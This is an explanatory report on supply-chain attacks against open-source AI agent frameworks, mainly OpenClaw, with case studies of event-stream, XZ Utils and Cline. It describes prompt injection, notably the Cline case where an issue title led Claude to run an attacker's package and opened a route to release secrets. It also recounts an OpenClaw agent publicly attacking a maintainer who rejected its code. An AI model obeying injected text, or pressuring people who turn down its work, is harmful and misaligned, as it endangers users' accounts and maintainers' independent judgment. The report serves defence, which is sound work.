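# Supply-chain compromise of open-source AI agent frameworks that hold email, browser and credential access

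## Agent frameworks and the software they are built from

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. An AI agent framework is software that connects the model to tools, such as a command line, a web browser or an email account, and carries out the actions specified in the model's output. Several popular frameworks are open source, so anyone can read the code, propose changes and publish add-ons.

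In a supply-chain compromise, an attacker puts hostile code or instructions into software before it reaches users, who then install it themselves. Open-source projects have dealt with such attacks for years, mostly in software that developers use to build other programs. An agent framework differs as a target because it may already have access to its user's mailbox, chat accounts and files when the hostile code arrives.

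### The parts of OpenClaw

OpenClaw is an open-source personal assistant that, according to TechSpot, launched in November 2025 and moved to a nonprofit foundation in July 2026. In a simple example from its developers, the agent watches an inbox for emails from a child's school and sends the parent a Telegram message when homework is due, which requires standing access to two accounts.

The central part of OpenClaw is the Gateway, a program that runs continuously on the user's computer or a rented server. According to OpenClaw's *Gateway architecture*, a single Gateway holds the connections to every messaging channel, including WhatsApp, Telegram, Slack, Discord, Signal and iMessage. Phones and other computers can pair with it as "nodes" and offer the agent their cameras, screen recordings and locations.

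When a message comes in, the Gateway passes it to a language model of the user's choice. The model replies with text or a request to use a tool. The Gateway runs the tool and returns the result to the model, and this may repeat until the task is finished. The tools can run shell commands, read and write files, control a browser and send messages. The Gateway also saves session transcripts, which it can index as a memory for later sessions.

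All of this belongs to the core, the framework's own program. Users can extend the core with plugins, which are code that the Gateway loads and runs, and skills, which are written instructions for the model, often with scripts attached. Both usually come from a registry, a public service that stores packages or skills and lets anyone download them. The main registry for JavaScript software, npm, carries the OpenClaw core and many plugins, while the project's own registry, ClawHub, carries skills. Plugins run in the same process as the Gateway, and the project treats them as trusted code, according to GitLab's *GHSA-ff98-w8hj-qrxf* (2026), an entry in a database of security advisories. A plugin can therefore reach almost anything the Gateway can.

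That includes a good many credentials. OpenClaw's *Secrets, storage, and logs* lists where they sit, nearly all of them in one folder, `~/.openclaw`:

- The WhatsApp login has its own file.
- Slack, Discord and Telegram tokens can sit in the main configuration file.
- One database holds the tokens that let the agent use outside services without a password.
- A separate database for each agent holds its accounts with model providers, along with transcripts that may contain private messages.

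The maintainers advise users to assume that anything in the folder may contain secrets. Krebs on Security (2026) reported a warning from the penetration tester Jamieson O'Reilly that leaving a misconfigured OpenClaw web interface open to the internet lets outsiders read the complete configuration, including API keys, bot tokens and signing keys.

### Whom OpenClaw trusts

Under OpenClaw's *Security trust model*, each Gateway serves one person, or one team whose members trust each other. Anyone who authenticates to the Gateway counts as a trusted operator. Teams can give members different roles, but the maintainers regard these as aids to collaboration and tell users who need isolation to run separate Gateways. Anyone who can message an agent with tools shares its permission to use them.

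Anyone who can change the files in `~/.openclaw` also counts as a trusted operator. This is reasonable for people, since someone with that much access to the machine could do as they liked anyway. But a malicious package running under the user's account can change those files too, so it is already inside the trust boundary, and the Gateway's login checks do nothing to stop it.

Two default settings increase what such a package, or a misled model, can do. The agent runs shell commands on the host computer without asking the user first, which the maintainers call an intentional choice for the single-operator case. Sandboxing, which limits the files and network connections a program can reach, is also off. When a user turns it on, the standard Docker sandbox described in OpenClaw's *The trust boundary* has no network access, a read-only root file system and no administrator rights, but it confines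 only the tools. OpenClaw's *Sandboxing* notes that the Gateway stays on the host, and the Gateway holds the credentials.

Security engineers use the term ambient authority for access that a program has merely because it runs as the user, without anyone granting it for the task. A parent who connects an inbox to the agent has granted access only to that inbox, but with the default settings the agent can also use a shell command to open tax returns on the same computer. Moving passwords into a separate vault helps only in part. OpenClaw's documentation warns that the agent can still read any plaintext copies left in files it can access.

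The maintainers also assume that other people will manipulate the model. The usual method is prompt injection, in which someone places text in the data a model reads and the model follows it as an instruction. For example, an email might include an instruction to forward the last ten messages to a stranger. The project advises users to decide first who may talk to the agent, then where it may act, and to expect that the model can be fooled within those limits. OpenClaw's maintainers therefore accept a report of prompt injection as a vulnerability only if the reporter shows that the injection got past a policy, a login check or a sandbox.

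### What version 2.0 changed

OpenClaw 2.0 (release number 2026.8.1) came out at the end of August 2026. Its developers describe it as by far their largest update, with over 16,000 pull requests (proposed code changes), roughly half of all those the project had ever merged. Much of the work went into making setup easier. The installer now looks for AI access that the user already has, such as a ChatGPT or Claude sign-in or an API key. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *The OpenClaw 2.0 release moves your sessions into SQLite* that the installer tests whether the chosen model can answer before it saves the credential.

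The security changes were substantial as well. OpenClaw's *v2026.8.1* (2026) lists several that bear on supply chains:

- Before installing an external plugin, the user sees a review of the capabilities it requests, and sees another if an update requests more.
- ClawHub installs that draw on GitHub now require a full commit SHA, an identifier computed from the content itself. A branch or tag name, which the installer accepted before, can later point to different code.
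- A new Secret Store can insert a protected password into certain web requests without showing it to the model.
- Users can limit a session to read-only, guarded or workspace access, and an approval now applies only to the exact command that the user reviewed.

The release notes list gaps in each of these features. The Secret Store does not encrypt its contents on disk and relies on file permissions. Already enabled plugins keep their old access, and plugins bundled with OpenClaw skip the capability review. Existing sessions without a permission mode keep their previous settings. The review also shows only what a plugin requests, so users still have to rely on the registry and on code review to tell whether the plugin is trustworthy.

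Commands still ran directly on the host by default. Isolated containers for sessions on paired machines and an allowlist for the traffic that carries stored secrets are available, but the user has to switch them on. A user who installed 2.0 and accepted every default would have a better record of approvals and a safer way to install plugins, but still nothing isolating the agent's shell from the rest of the account. A later release, OpenClaw's *v2026.10.1* (2026), centred on finding installed skills, interactive apps and full backups.

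### How other frameworks differ

TechSpot names Hermes, zeroclaw and goclaw as alternatives to OpenClaw. Of these, OpenClaw's maintainers compare their own program with Hermes Agent, from the AI company Nous Research. Hermes can move terminal, file and Python work to a separate backend while its parent process still handles tool requests. OpenClaw has a similar option that runs a session's coding work on a throwaway cloud machine. According to OpenClaw, that machine holds no lasting credentials for models, GitHub or cloud services, and the temporary ones it receives expire after ten minutes. The comparison comes from a competitor of Hermes, but it concludes that in both programs, what hostile code could reach depends on which tools, folders and network connections the user has enabled.

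Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, stores fewer kinds of data. OpenClaw's inventory of the Codex folder lists an account, configuration, plugins and past conversations, but no messaging logins. OpenClaw can also run Codex as a component. It then normally gives each agent a separate Codex folder and opens the user's own folder only if the user has configured it to. However, a feature for supervising existing Codex sessions uses the personal folder by default. Running one framework inside another can therefore expand access, and a user who thinks of them as two products may not notice.

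### From source code to running program

Installing OpenClaw takes one command, but many people handle the software before it reaches the user. In the simplest case, the user installs the core from npm.

The chain begins with the source code on GitHub. Anyone can propose a change, but it enters the project only if accepted by a maintainer, a person with the right to change the code or publish its releases. Version 2.0 had 933 contributors, of whom 569 were contributing for the first time. Users do not have to trust every contributor, but they do have to trust every maintainer, the security of every maintainer's account, and the care with which maintainers review strangers' code. That review is a large task when one release contains 16,000 changes.

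Next, a build pipeline, which is a set of automated jobs, tests the source, builds it into a package and publishes the release. OpenClaw's change notes show that its maintainers separated optional ClawHub publishing from the core release job. Someone who can edit the jobs, or tamper with a tool the jobs download, can add code to the package that never appears in the source on GitHub. Users therefore trust the people who control the pipeline, the tools it uses and the company whose machines run it.

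The pipeline then uploads the package to the npm registry, which has to verify that the upload comes from the project. One common proof is a publishing token, a secret that lets anyone who holds it upload new versions. Checking the token generally doesn't reveal who is using it. At this step, the user is trusting npm and everyone who can publish the package, including anyone who has copied the token.

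When the user runs the install command, npm also fetches OpenClaw's dependencies, the other people's packages it needs to work. Most of these have dependencies of their own. A package can specify an exact version of a dependency or a range. For example, `^1.4.0` means version 1.4.0 or any later version below 2.0.0, so the version npm installs may change from one day to the next. A lock file prevents this by listing exact versions together with hashes, which are short fingerprints of each file's content. OpenClaw's developers keep a lock file with their source code, but npm chooses the published core package's dependency versions at install time, and OpenClaw's documentation states that the package ships without a lock file of the kind npm would use. Two people who install the same version of OpenClaw a week apart may therefore get different dependency code. Both trust the maintainers of every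 package installed, including packages whose newest version no one at OpenClaw has reviewed.

Some packages also contain an install hook, a script that the package manager runs automatically during installation. Legitimate packages use hooks for tasks such as compiling code for the user's machine. A malicious hook runs with the user's ambient authority before the user has opened the program, so even uninstalling the package right away may be too late. OpenClaw's plugin installer blocks this route by passing npm an option that disables install scripts. When a user installs the OpenClaw core directly with npm, npm's own settings determine whether the scripts run.

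The installer also fixes a plugin's exact version before downloading it. According to OpenClaw's documentation, it then compares the installed version and fingerprint with the expected ones and undoes the installation if they differ. This check detects a file that changed during download from the registry, but not a plugin that was already malicious when its publisher uploaded it.

Finally, the user starts the Gateway, which loads the core, its dependencies and any plugins. These all share a process and an account, so nothing separates a malicious component from the others. Each update repeats the whole chain. Before version 2.0 the project had shipped 106 releases in 230 days, so users who updated promptly had to trust the same people again about every two days.

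Skills take a shorter path. A publisher uploads the instructions to ClawHub, the user installs them, and the model reads them. A harmful skill doesn't need a build step or an install hook, because its text can include instructions for the model to run commands with the agent's own tools. OpenClaw's *Threat model (MITRE ATLAS)* (2026), a draft from February 2026, lists the project's checks on new skills as the age of the publisher's GitHub account and a scan for suspicious patterns. It rates the remaining risk as critical. By that month, researchers had already found more than 800 malicious skills on ClawHub, according to Auth0's *OpenClaw's Credential Problem Is Not a Secrets Problem*.

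### What counts as a supply-chain compromise

A supply-chain compromise occurs when an attacker changes what the user installs, including the framework's core, its dependencies, plugins, skills and later updates to any of them. The attacker can tamper with an honest developer's work or publish something hostile where users are likely to download it. One way to apply this definition is to check whether the installed files contain something harmful that an attacker deliberately put there.

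A vulnerability in code that no one has tampered with fails this test. The user has exactly the files that the maintainers meant to ship, and the files contain a mistake. OSV's *OpenClaw's gateway config mutation guard allowed unsafe model-driven config writes*, an entry in a database of open-source vulnerabilities, describes a typical case. The Gateway kept a list of settings that the model was not allowed to change. The developers added new settings but did not keep the list up to date, so a manipulated model could alter some sensitive ones, including settings that affected how commands run. No attacker planted this gap, or the 24 vulnerabilities that the security firm Trail of Bits confirmed in an audit of OpenClaw, which ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026) summarizes.

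Prompt injection at run time also falls outside this report's definition of supply-chain compromise, because the hostile text arrives in an email or on a web page while the agent is working and does not change the installed files. OpenClaw's draft threat model makes the same distinction. It uses MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attack techniques against AI systems, to classify malicious skills as supply-chain compromise and hostile web pages or emails as prompt injection. However, the draft also counts tampering with an agent's configuration as supply-chain compromise. That attack requires access to a machine where OpenClaw is already running, so under this report's definition it is an ordinary break-in.

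The categories matter because they call for different remedies. Maintainers can fix an honest mistake by releasing a new version, but if an attacker controls the releases, the new version may itself be malicious. One kind of attack can also lead to another. If an agent follows instructions in a hostile email and installs a malicious skill, the attack begins as prompt injection and becomes a supply-chain compromise once the skill is installed.

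### Two hard cases

A skill that has been harmless for a year becomes a supply-chain compromise only when the user installs a malicious update. OpenClaw's threat model lists this as "skill update poisoning", in which the attacker takes over the owner's account or tricks the owner. The definition also covers an owner who turns malicious or sells the skill to someone who is, since the user's files change in the same way. Trust in a skill therefore has to apply to a particular version. OpenClaw moved in this direction with 2.0, which ties each security verdict to an exact publisher and version, so a clean result for the old release does not carry over to the new one.

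The second case is harder to classify. Suppose a legitimate skill has the model fetch the latest instructions from a website each time it runs, and an attacker takes over the website. The agent may then do what it would have done after a poisoned update, but no installed file has changed, so by the definition this is prompt injection.

The narrower definition, which excludes the web page, is useful in practice because a fingerprint of the skill would match throughout the attack, and any defence that checks installed files would find nothing wrong. The page could still be seen as a dependency that nobody has pinned to a version, since the skill's author chose to rely on it and the user's safety depends on whoever controls it, as with any package. OpenClaw 2.0 marks text from the web as untrusted before the model sees it, but the skill contains an instruction to follow that text, which conflicts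 with the warning.

Small changes to this example would make it a supply-chain compromise. If the page offers a script and the skill has the agent download and install it, the website becomes a source of the user's software, and an attacker who replaces the script has compromised the supply chain. The same is true if the skill's author published harmless-looking instructions, planning from the start to use them to load hostile ones later. In that case the attacker wrote the file that the user installed, even though a reviewer who read it on the first day might have found nothing wrong.

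## When an attacker becomes a trusted maintainer

In a maintainer takeover, the people who run a project give an attacker a legitimate right to change its code or publish its releases. They may do this because the attacker has been helpful, they are tired of the work, or the attacker has bought the project. Someone who steals a publishing token can also publish releases, but has to act before the owner notices and cancels it, while a maintainer can take as long as they like. In the XZ Utils case, the attacker published ordinary releases for eleven months before the first hostile one.

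### The event-stream package

Dominic Tarr wrote the npm package event-stream for fun and to learn. It helps JavaScript programs handle data piece by piece. By 2018 he had stopped using it, and its only changes in about two years had been cosmetic edits to its README file, according to Snyk's *Malicious code found in npm package event-stream downloaded 8 million times*. An account named right9ctrl then offered to take over the work. The volunteer had first made a series of useful contributions, according to CNCF's *The event-stream vulnerability*. Tarr handed over the package, including the right to publish it on npm.

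In his *statement on event-stream compromise*, Tarr (2018) said he got nothing from maintaining a popular package, even though it brought far more responsibility. He had shared publishing rights before, as many npm authors had since the registry's early days, and he thought the custom "worked really well before bitcoin got popular".

The new maintainer released version 3.3.6 of event-stream on 9 September 2018, according to npm's *Details about the event-stream incident* (2018), or on 4 September, according to CNCF. It added one new dependency, a small package called flatmap-stream, which contained encrypted code disguised as test data. The package used the text description of whichever project had loaded it as the decryption key. Only the description of Copay, a bitcoin wallet, worked, so the code did nothing on other developers' machines.

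When Copay's developers ran one of their release scripts, the hidden code copied itself into the app they were about to ship. On a customer's device, it checked the account balance. If it found more than 100 bitcoin or 1,000 bitcoin cash, it sent the account data and private keys to the attacker's server. Copay first said no affected version had reached the public, but later confirmed that versions 5.0.2 to 5.1.0 contained the code.

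npm's security team learned of the attack on 26 November, eleven weeks after the release, and took over the package. By then people had downloaded event-stream about 8 million times, Snyk reported. Almost none of them were targets. The attacker wanted Copay's customers and reached them by taking over a package that Copay's developers relied on and had no part in running.

### XZ Utils and Jia Tan

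XZ Utils is a set of compression tools found in most Linux distributions. Lasse Collin designed its file format with some help between 2005 and 2008 and was still maintaining the project without pay in 2021. In *Timeline of the xz open source attack*, Russ Cox (2024) reconstructs what happened next from emails and code records.

On 29 October 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan sent the project a harmless patch that added a settings file for text editors. A month later Jia Tan sent a second, which fixed an apparent problem with reproducible builds. More useful patches followed, and Collin merged the first of them in February 2022.

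In April, strangers began to complain. "Jigar Kumar" wrote that patches spent years on the mailing list, although Collin had already accepted four of Jia Tan's. In May "Dennis Ens" asked whether anyone still maintained the Java version of XZ. Collin apologised for being slow and wrote that Jia Tan might have a bigger role in future. In June Kumar replied to the thread that nothing would progress until there was a new maintainer. Collin answered that he had not lost interest but was limited by long-term mental health problems, and that XZ was "an unpaid hobby project". Ens said he was sorry to hear it and suggested that Collin hand over part of the work. On 29 June Collin wrote that Jia Tan was "practically a co-maintainer already".

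The journalist Brian Krebs noted that many of the email addresses in this campaign appear nowhere else on the internet, even in leaked data. Cox concludes that the senders were probably sock puppets, fake identities created to push Collin into sharing control.

Jia Tan gained more control over the project during about the next year. In November 2022, Collin's bug-report address began forwarding to Jia Tan as well as to Collin. By the end of December Jia Tan could add code to the repository directly, and on 18 March 2023 they published their first release, less than 17 months after their first patch. Two days later they changed the settings of Google's automated bug-finding service so that its reports came to them. In January 2024 they moved the project's website to a page they controlled. Each change could have been routine for a new maintainer, but together they meant that someone who found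 a problem with XZ would probably report it to the attacker.

### How the XZ backdoor worked

Linux distributions often build software from a release archive that the maintainer uploads, not from the Git repository. These archives usually contain extra build files, so a file that is missing from Git looks normal. Jia Tan split the attack between the archive and the repository.

On 23 February 2024, Jia Tan added the hostile code to the repository in files disguised as test samples. The folder's README had long stated that many of the samples had no readable source code because people had made them by hand. The next day, Jia Tan published version 5.6.0, whose archive contained an altered copy of a common build script, `build-to-host.m4`, that activated the hidden code. Collin points out in *xz backdoor* that this trigger was never in the Git repository and that the test files are harmless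 without it. The signatures on the archives were genuine because Jia Tan had signed them as a real maintainer.

The attack then ran in several steps, which Freund (2024), in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, traced:

1. The altered script checked that it was running on 64-bit Linux with the usual compiler, as part of building a Debian or RPM package. Otherwise it stopped.
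2. It unpacked the code from the test files and built it into liblzma, the XZ library that other programs use.
3. On Debian and several other distributions, the SSH server, which lets people log in to a computer remotely, loaded liblzma. SSH does not need compression from XZ, but the distributions had modified it to work with the startup manager systemd, which did use the library.
4. As the server started, the backdoor redirected a function that SSH uses to check login keys to its own code.

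The attacker could then send a hidden command at the start of a connection and have the server run it without logging in.

To get the new version to users, Jia Tan emailed a Fedora developer and asked for Fedora to update to it. In March 2024, an account called Hans Jansen asked Debian to adopt the next release, 5.6.1, and messages from other unknown addresses supported the request. Jansen had sent XZ the patches that created the backdoor's entry point in June 2023.

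### How Andres Freund noticed

Freund, a developer at Microsoft, noticed that SSH logins on a development version of Debian were taking a lot of processor time. Valgrind, a tool that looks for memory errors, was also reporting problems in liblzma. He timed a failed login at about 0.8 seconds, up from 0.3.

The extra half second came from the backdoor searching memory for the functions it was designed to replace. It took Freund some work to trace, because the code stayed inactive under some debugging tools and at first showed no delay when he started the server by hand. He initially suspected Debian's own package, then found that the XZ project's release archives contained a line of build script missing from its Git repository.

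Freund reported the backdoor privately on 28 March and publicly the next day, 34 days after version 5.6.0 came out. By then, the hostile versions had reached mostly pre-release versions of Linux distributions. Freund wrote that he was not a security researcher, and he had not been looking for a backdoor. If the code had run faster and caused no memory errors, he would have had little reason to investigate.

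### A browser extension under a new owner

Some maintainers sell their projects. In *The security risks of changing package owners*, npm describes how the maintainer of koa-router, a JavaScript package, offered it for sale to support their work. Sales are a particular concern for browser extensions, which can often read the pages a user visits and act in accounts where the user is logged in. An agent that controls a browser has similar access.

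The Great Suspender was a Chrome extension with about two million users that saved memory by putting unused tabs to sleep. Its developer sold it to an unidentified buyer in June 2020. The buyer later released a version on the Chrome Web Store that did not match the public source code and could run scripts from a remote server. Google removed the extension in February 2021, saying it contained malware. Because Chrome updates extensions automatically, users who had trusted the original developer received the buyer's code without making a new decision.

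### Could this happen to an agent framework?

Nobody has publicly confirmed a takeover of this kind in an agent framework. The argument that one could happen is roughly that only a few people can publish a framework's releases, an outsider can become one of them through helpful work, reviewers will miss a well-hidden change, and users will install the update before anyone finds it. All of this was true of event-stream. It was also true of XZ, except that most users had not yet received the update when the backdoor was found. OpenClaw has published enough about how it works to test each of these claims.

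### Few people hold release rights

OpenClaw produces daily reports on its maintainers from GitHub and Discord records, using a process described in its *Reports And Data*. Its activity report for 23 May 2026 lists 45 people with access to the project and marks four of them "release": Peter Steinberger, who created OpenClaw; Vincent Koc, now its chief architect; Patrick Erichsen, who is responsible for ClawHub; and a maintainer listed as Shadow. The reports for 11 and 25 May give the roles of other maintainers but mark no one else "release". About a dozen people appear in all three reports without a role, so more than four people may have the "release" role.

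OpenClaw's *Release policy* separates write access from release approval, so being able to change the code is not enough to publish it. A release needs a signed tag and a person's approval, and normally goes to beta testers first. OpenClaw's *Release Branches*, part of the maintainer handbook, tells maintainers to ask Steinberger when they want a particular fix included. It also forbids publishing the core with a token stored on someone's own computer. Instead, the build pipeline uploads the core through trusted publishing, which uses a short-lived credential tied to that pipeline.

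Write access alone, which Jia Tan had in December 2022 before making any releases, would therefore not be enough to publish OpenClaw. A hostile maintainer with release rights would be harder to stop, because the policy lets the person who prepares a release also approve it if GitHub lists them as an eligible reviewer.

An AI agent can also do much of the work of preparing a release. OpenClaw has a skill meant to take an agent through the whole release process, and it includes an instruction to ask permission before publishing. The release instructions are in the same public repository as the code, so a contributor could affect how later releases are made by getting a bad change to those instructions accepted, although a person would still have to approve each release.

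OpenClaw is much better funded than event-stream or XZ were. Its foundation announcement lists full-time engineers, and companies contribute additional people. Maintainers on the May rosters work for Microsoft, OpenAI, Tencent, Red Hat, Atlassian, Nvidia and Hugging Face. The announcement also says Steinberger, who joined OpenAI in 2026, "keeps making the calls", especially on technical matters. If strangers told him to step aside, they would have to deal with a paid team and several large companies, whereas Collin had to answer them alone. The kind of pressure that worked on XZ would probably fail here.

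The foundation pays people to work on OpenClaw, but many of the packages that npm installs with it may each have a single volunteer maintainer. Tarr warned in 2018 that people's dependency trees probably contained many other modules that had become a burden to their authors. In GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it* (2026), Koc says the team reviewed its dependencies closely, cut the number in the core and got to know the people behind those that remained. Knowing them should make it easier to notice when one is burnt out or about to hand a package to a stranger.

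There is less evidence about Hermes Agent. Nous Research owns it, so presumably controls its releases, but ownership doesn't always show who has access. Many of the people with access to OpenClaw work for someone other than the foundation.

### An outsider can earn those rights

OpenClaw openly recruits maintainers from among its contributors. In its contribution guide in March 2026, it invited experienced contributors to apply by email with links to their pull requests, and told people without any to submit some first. According to the guide, the project was adding maintainers selectively and expected them to be consistently active. The handbook mentions trial maintainers, so at least some people go through a trial period.

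In the GitHub interview, several maintainers describe how they got involved. Koc got Steinberger's attention only after he started working on security. Brad Groux wanted a Microsoft Teams plugin, and Val Alexander began by answering questions in voice chat. Steinberger started the project in November 2025, and Koc had release rights by late May 2026. Koc is a publicly known engineer who appears on video under his own name, and nothing about his route is suspicious. But it shows that a newcomer could be trusted to publish after about six months, roughly a third of the time Jia Tan took.

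The maintainers know more about each other than Collin knew about Jia Tan, for whom he had only a name and an email address. Many have an employer who can vouch for them, and some have met on camera. An impostor would need a cover story that holds up on video calls and possibly in a job application. This makes the attack harder mostly for someone who wants a senior role, because an attacker can get one malicious change merged without being a maintainer.

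AI has made it much easier to produce a long record of contributions. Josh Lehman, another maintainer, told GitHub that some contributors had each used what he called automated software factories to open several hundred pull requests. Other people copied existing pull requests and submitted them as their own. Koc said they wanted the badges showing how many of a person's changes the project had merged, which maintainers had been using as a sign of trust.

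In other cases, the contributor was itself an AI agent rather than a person using automation. In February 2026 the security company Socket reported on a GitHub account called Kai Gritun, which introduced itself to maintainers by email as an autonomous AI agent. In about two weeks it had opened around a hundred pull requests in nearly as many projects, and maintainers had merged some of them. Its emails cited changes merged into OpenClaw as a qualification. Socket reported no hostile code, and the account seemed to be looking for paid work.

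The same month, Scott Shambaugh, a maintainer of the Python charting library Matplotlib, closed a pull request from an OpenClaw agent. The agent then published a blog post attacking him personally for rejecting its code. Nobody has shown that either agent was part of a plan to take over a project, and neither became a maintainer. Their actions resemble two parts of the XZ campaign, the helpful patches and the public pressure. Jia Tan spent more than two years on that one project, but an attacker using agents could now attempt both tactics on many projects at once.

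With so many contributions arriving, each one is also weaker evidence that the contributor can be trusted. Steinberger now looks for the contributor's conversation with their AI agent, screenshots of tests, and signs that they have thought about how a feature fits into the project. These are better evidence that someone did the work than a count of merged changes, but they are less useful for judging intentions. Jia Tan could have supplied all of them with every honest patch, and an AI agent could generate a convincing transcript on request.

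### Reviewers miss a well-hidden change

Both earlier attackers hid their code in what looked like test data, which people rarely read, and made it inactive on most machines. Reviewing the Git repository could not have exposed the XZ trigger, because it was only in the release archive. But a careful maintainer can also miss a malicious change in plain text. On 28 February 2024, Jia Tan's changes to XZ included a small typo in a check for Landlock, a Linux sandboxing feature. The typo made the check fail every time, which turned the protection off. The records list Collin as the committer, and Cox thinks Collin probably missed the typo.

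OpenClaw's maintainers have far more to read. OpenClaw classed 6,364 of the changes in version 2.0 as mainly internal, such as tests, build jobs and release work. The XZ attacker hid the backdoor in the same parts of XZ. OpenClaw's next release was much smaller but still had 922 pull requests from 241 contributors, according to OpenClaw. On 25 May 2026 alone, people opened 242 pull requests across the project's repositories and maintainers merged 176.

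The maintainers have responded by using AI to review AI-written code. Alexander runs GitHub Copilot on every AI-written pull request he gets, and the project has its own review tool, ClawSweeper, which labels changes by risk. An AI reviewer can read every line of every test file, which no volunteer will do. It might well flag a strange binary sample that none of the project's tests use, like the one in XZ 5.6.0. This is a serious reason to doubt that an attack like those of 2018 and 2024 would work as well today.

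AI review has limits too. OpenClaw's *Maintainer Handbook* calls automated checks "backstops, not brains". A model that reviews only the repository misses anything outside it, just as a human reviewer would. The model also reads text the contributor wrote, which could include a prompt injection aimed at it.

Under the handbook, maintainers are supposed to discuss certain changes with each other first, including new core dependencies and changes of more than about 5,000 lines. That rule would have caught the new dependency in event-stream if someone other than the attacker had been there to take part. It would be less useful against a change like the Landlock typo, which is small and adds no dependency.

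An attacker may be able to weaken an agent framework openly, without hiding any code. Frameworks have many settings that control what the agent may do without asking, and users often want them loosened. OpenClaw's maintainers told GitHub that tighter restrictions on an agent's workspace led to complaints. An attacker could propose a weaker default as a fix for those complaints and use a few sock puppets to add to them. Reviewers might accept the change even though they understood exactly what it did. Good code review does little to prevent this, because the decision is about how much risk users should take.

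### Users take updates quickly

Package managers installed event-stream 3.3.6 because it was the newest version allowed, and few users would have chosen it deliberately. OpenClaw users who install from npm get the latest stable release in much the same way, and before version 2.0 the project published one about every two days. At that rate, it would have published around 40 releases in the eleven weeks it took to discover the event-stream attack.

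XZ shows how much slow adoption of new versions can protect users. Debian added the backdoored version to its unstable branch within two days, and Fedora put it in a beta, but most people were using older releases that the distributions had already tested. The attackers spent much of March trying to speed up adoption. They had reason to hurry because systemd's developers had accepted a change on 5 March that would stop SSH from loading liblzma.

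Quick updates also help defenders. On the day Freund reported the backdoor in XZ, Debian replaced the bad version with the old code, numbered `5.6.1+really5.4.5-1`. Package managers would treat that number as newer, so the usual update process removed the backdoor. A project that updates every two days can send out a repair just as fast, provided that someone honest still controls its releases. But the repair can't protect passwords the attacker has already copied, and an agent framework may hold many passwords.

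OpenClaw users now have some slower ways to get new releases. The project's extended-stable channel stays on the previous month's version and receives maintenance fixes. Fedora accepted OpenClaw into its development branch in August 2026, three months after Rix (2026) proposed it in *Review Request*, so some users will get the program from packagers who can hold back a release that looks wrong. But Debian's packagers saw nothing wrong with the first backdoored version of XZ, which moved from unstable into the testing branch ten days after Jia Tan published it.

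## When publishing rights are stolen

An attacker can publish a malicious release by impersonating a maintainer instead of becoming one. In these attacks, the real maintainers are honest, and their source code often stays clean.

Impersonating a maintainer is much faster than a takeover like the one at XZ Utils, which took more than two years. In 2026 attackers impersonated the maintainers of Cline, LiteLLM and Microsoft's agent-framework, three projects for building or running AI agents. None of the malicious releases stayed up for much more than eight hours. But in two of the three attacks, the software copied passwords and keys as soon as it ran, so removing the release did not help people who had already run it.

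### How attackers get publishing rights

Some attackers target a maintainer's account. A phishing email might appear to come from the registry and link to a copy of its login page. If the maintainer enters a password there, the attacker can log in and publish. A one-time code from a phone offers limited protection, because the fake page can ask for the code too and the attacker can use it immediately. PyPI, the main registry for Python software, has required a second login factor for publishing since the start of 2024. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) recommends a hardware key, which resists phishing, and advises maintainers to protect their email and GitHub accounts as well.

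An attacker with a leaked publishing token doesn't need to log in. The token works without a password or a one-time code because automated jobs have to publish without a person present. Developers keep tokens in configuration files on their computers or in the settings of a build service, where other software may be able to read them. PyPI warns that a thief can use such a token long after taking it, even if the owner never noticed the theft.

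An attacker can also hijack the build pipeline by running their own code in its jobs. Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) gives the example of Ultralytics, a Python package for image recognition. In December 2024 attackers exploited a badly configured trigger in GitHub Actions, GitHub's service for running automated jobs, and published malicious versions of the package on PyPI.

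Attacks often combine these routes. At LiteLLM, and probably at Cline, a weakness in the pipeline exposed a token, which the attacker then used from outside the pipeline. This bypassed any checks built into it, such as human approval before each release.

### How an issue title could reach Cline's release secrets

Cline is an open-source AI coding agent best known as an extension for code editors such as VS Code. It is also available as a command-line program on npm. The project had recently celebrated five million installs.

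Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) traces the incident to 21 December 2025, when the developers added an automated workflow to sort new issues, the public bug reports and requests on a project's GitHub page. The workflow passed each issue to Claude, Anthropic's language model, and let the model run shell commands. Anyone with a GitHub account could start the workflow by opening an issue, and it copied the issue's title straight into the prompt. A title written as an instruction could therefore lead the model to install a package whose install hook contained an attacker's code.

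This would not have been enough to publish anything. The workflow could read the repository and write to issues, and the only secret it could access directly was the key Cline used to access Claude. But an attacker could reach the release secrets through a shared cache. Build jobs save downloaded dependencies in a cache so that later jobs start faster, and on GitHub every workflow that runs on a project's main branch can read and write the same cache. Cline's nightly job, which published test versions, loaded its dependencies from this cache.

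GitHub does not let a workflow overwrite an existing cache entry, but it deletes the least recently used entries when the total exceeds 10 GB. Until November 2025 it did this only once every 24 hours. Since then it has done so immediately, which made the attack much easier. An attacker could fill the cache with junk until GitHub deleted the real entries, then save hostile files under the names the nightly job looked for. At about 2 a.m. UTC the job would load those files and run the attacker's code. That job held the publishing secrets for npm and two stores that distribute the editor extension.

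Cline used these secrets to publish nightly test versions, but they could also be used to publish production releases. The two extension stores tie a token to the publisher, not to a particular extension, and on npm Cline used one package for both nightly and production releases. Cline's production release process required a maintainer's approval, but someone with a copy of the token could skip that process and upload directly to the registry.

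### What Khan showed and what the attacker did

The security researcher Adnan Khan found the flaw in late December and reported it to Cline on 1 January. He tried again three times over the next five weeks, once by messaging the chief executive, but received only a ticket number. On 9 February he published the details in *Clinejection* (2026), and Cline removed the workflow within 30 minutes.

Khan had tested the opening step, in which a stranger's text makes the model run commands, on a copy of Cline's repository with his own key for Claude. The model ran his code in every attempt. He did not carry out the attack on Cline's real pipeline, but he gave a strong argument that the later steps would lead to the release secrets. He based it on Cline's workflow files and on his experience with the same cache technique, which he had used elsewhere and built into an open-source tool called Cacheract.

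Between 31 January and 3 February, before Khan published anything, Cline's nightly jobs failed in an unusual way that matches a trace left by Cacheract, a tool Khan wrote. He concluded that someone else had poisoned the cache, possibly with Cacheract. He thought the issue workflow was the most obvious way in but could not confirm that it had been used.

On 10 February Khan received an anonymous email whose sender claimed to have working Cline credentials for npm and OpenVSX, one of the two extension stores. He forwarded it to Cline, which replied the next day that it had cancelled all its publishing tokens. But the team had deleted the wrong npm token on 9 February. They had checked npm's management page for the organisation, which showed no active tokens, but that page did not list the exposed one.

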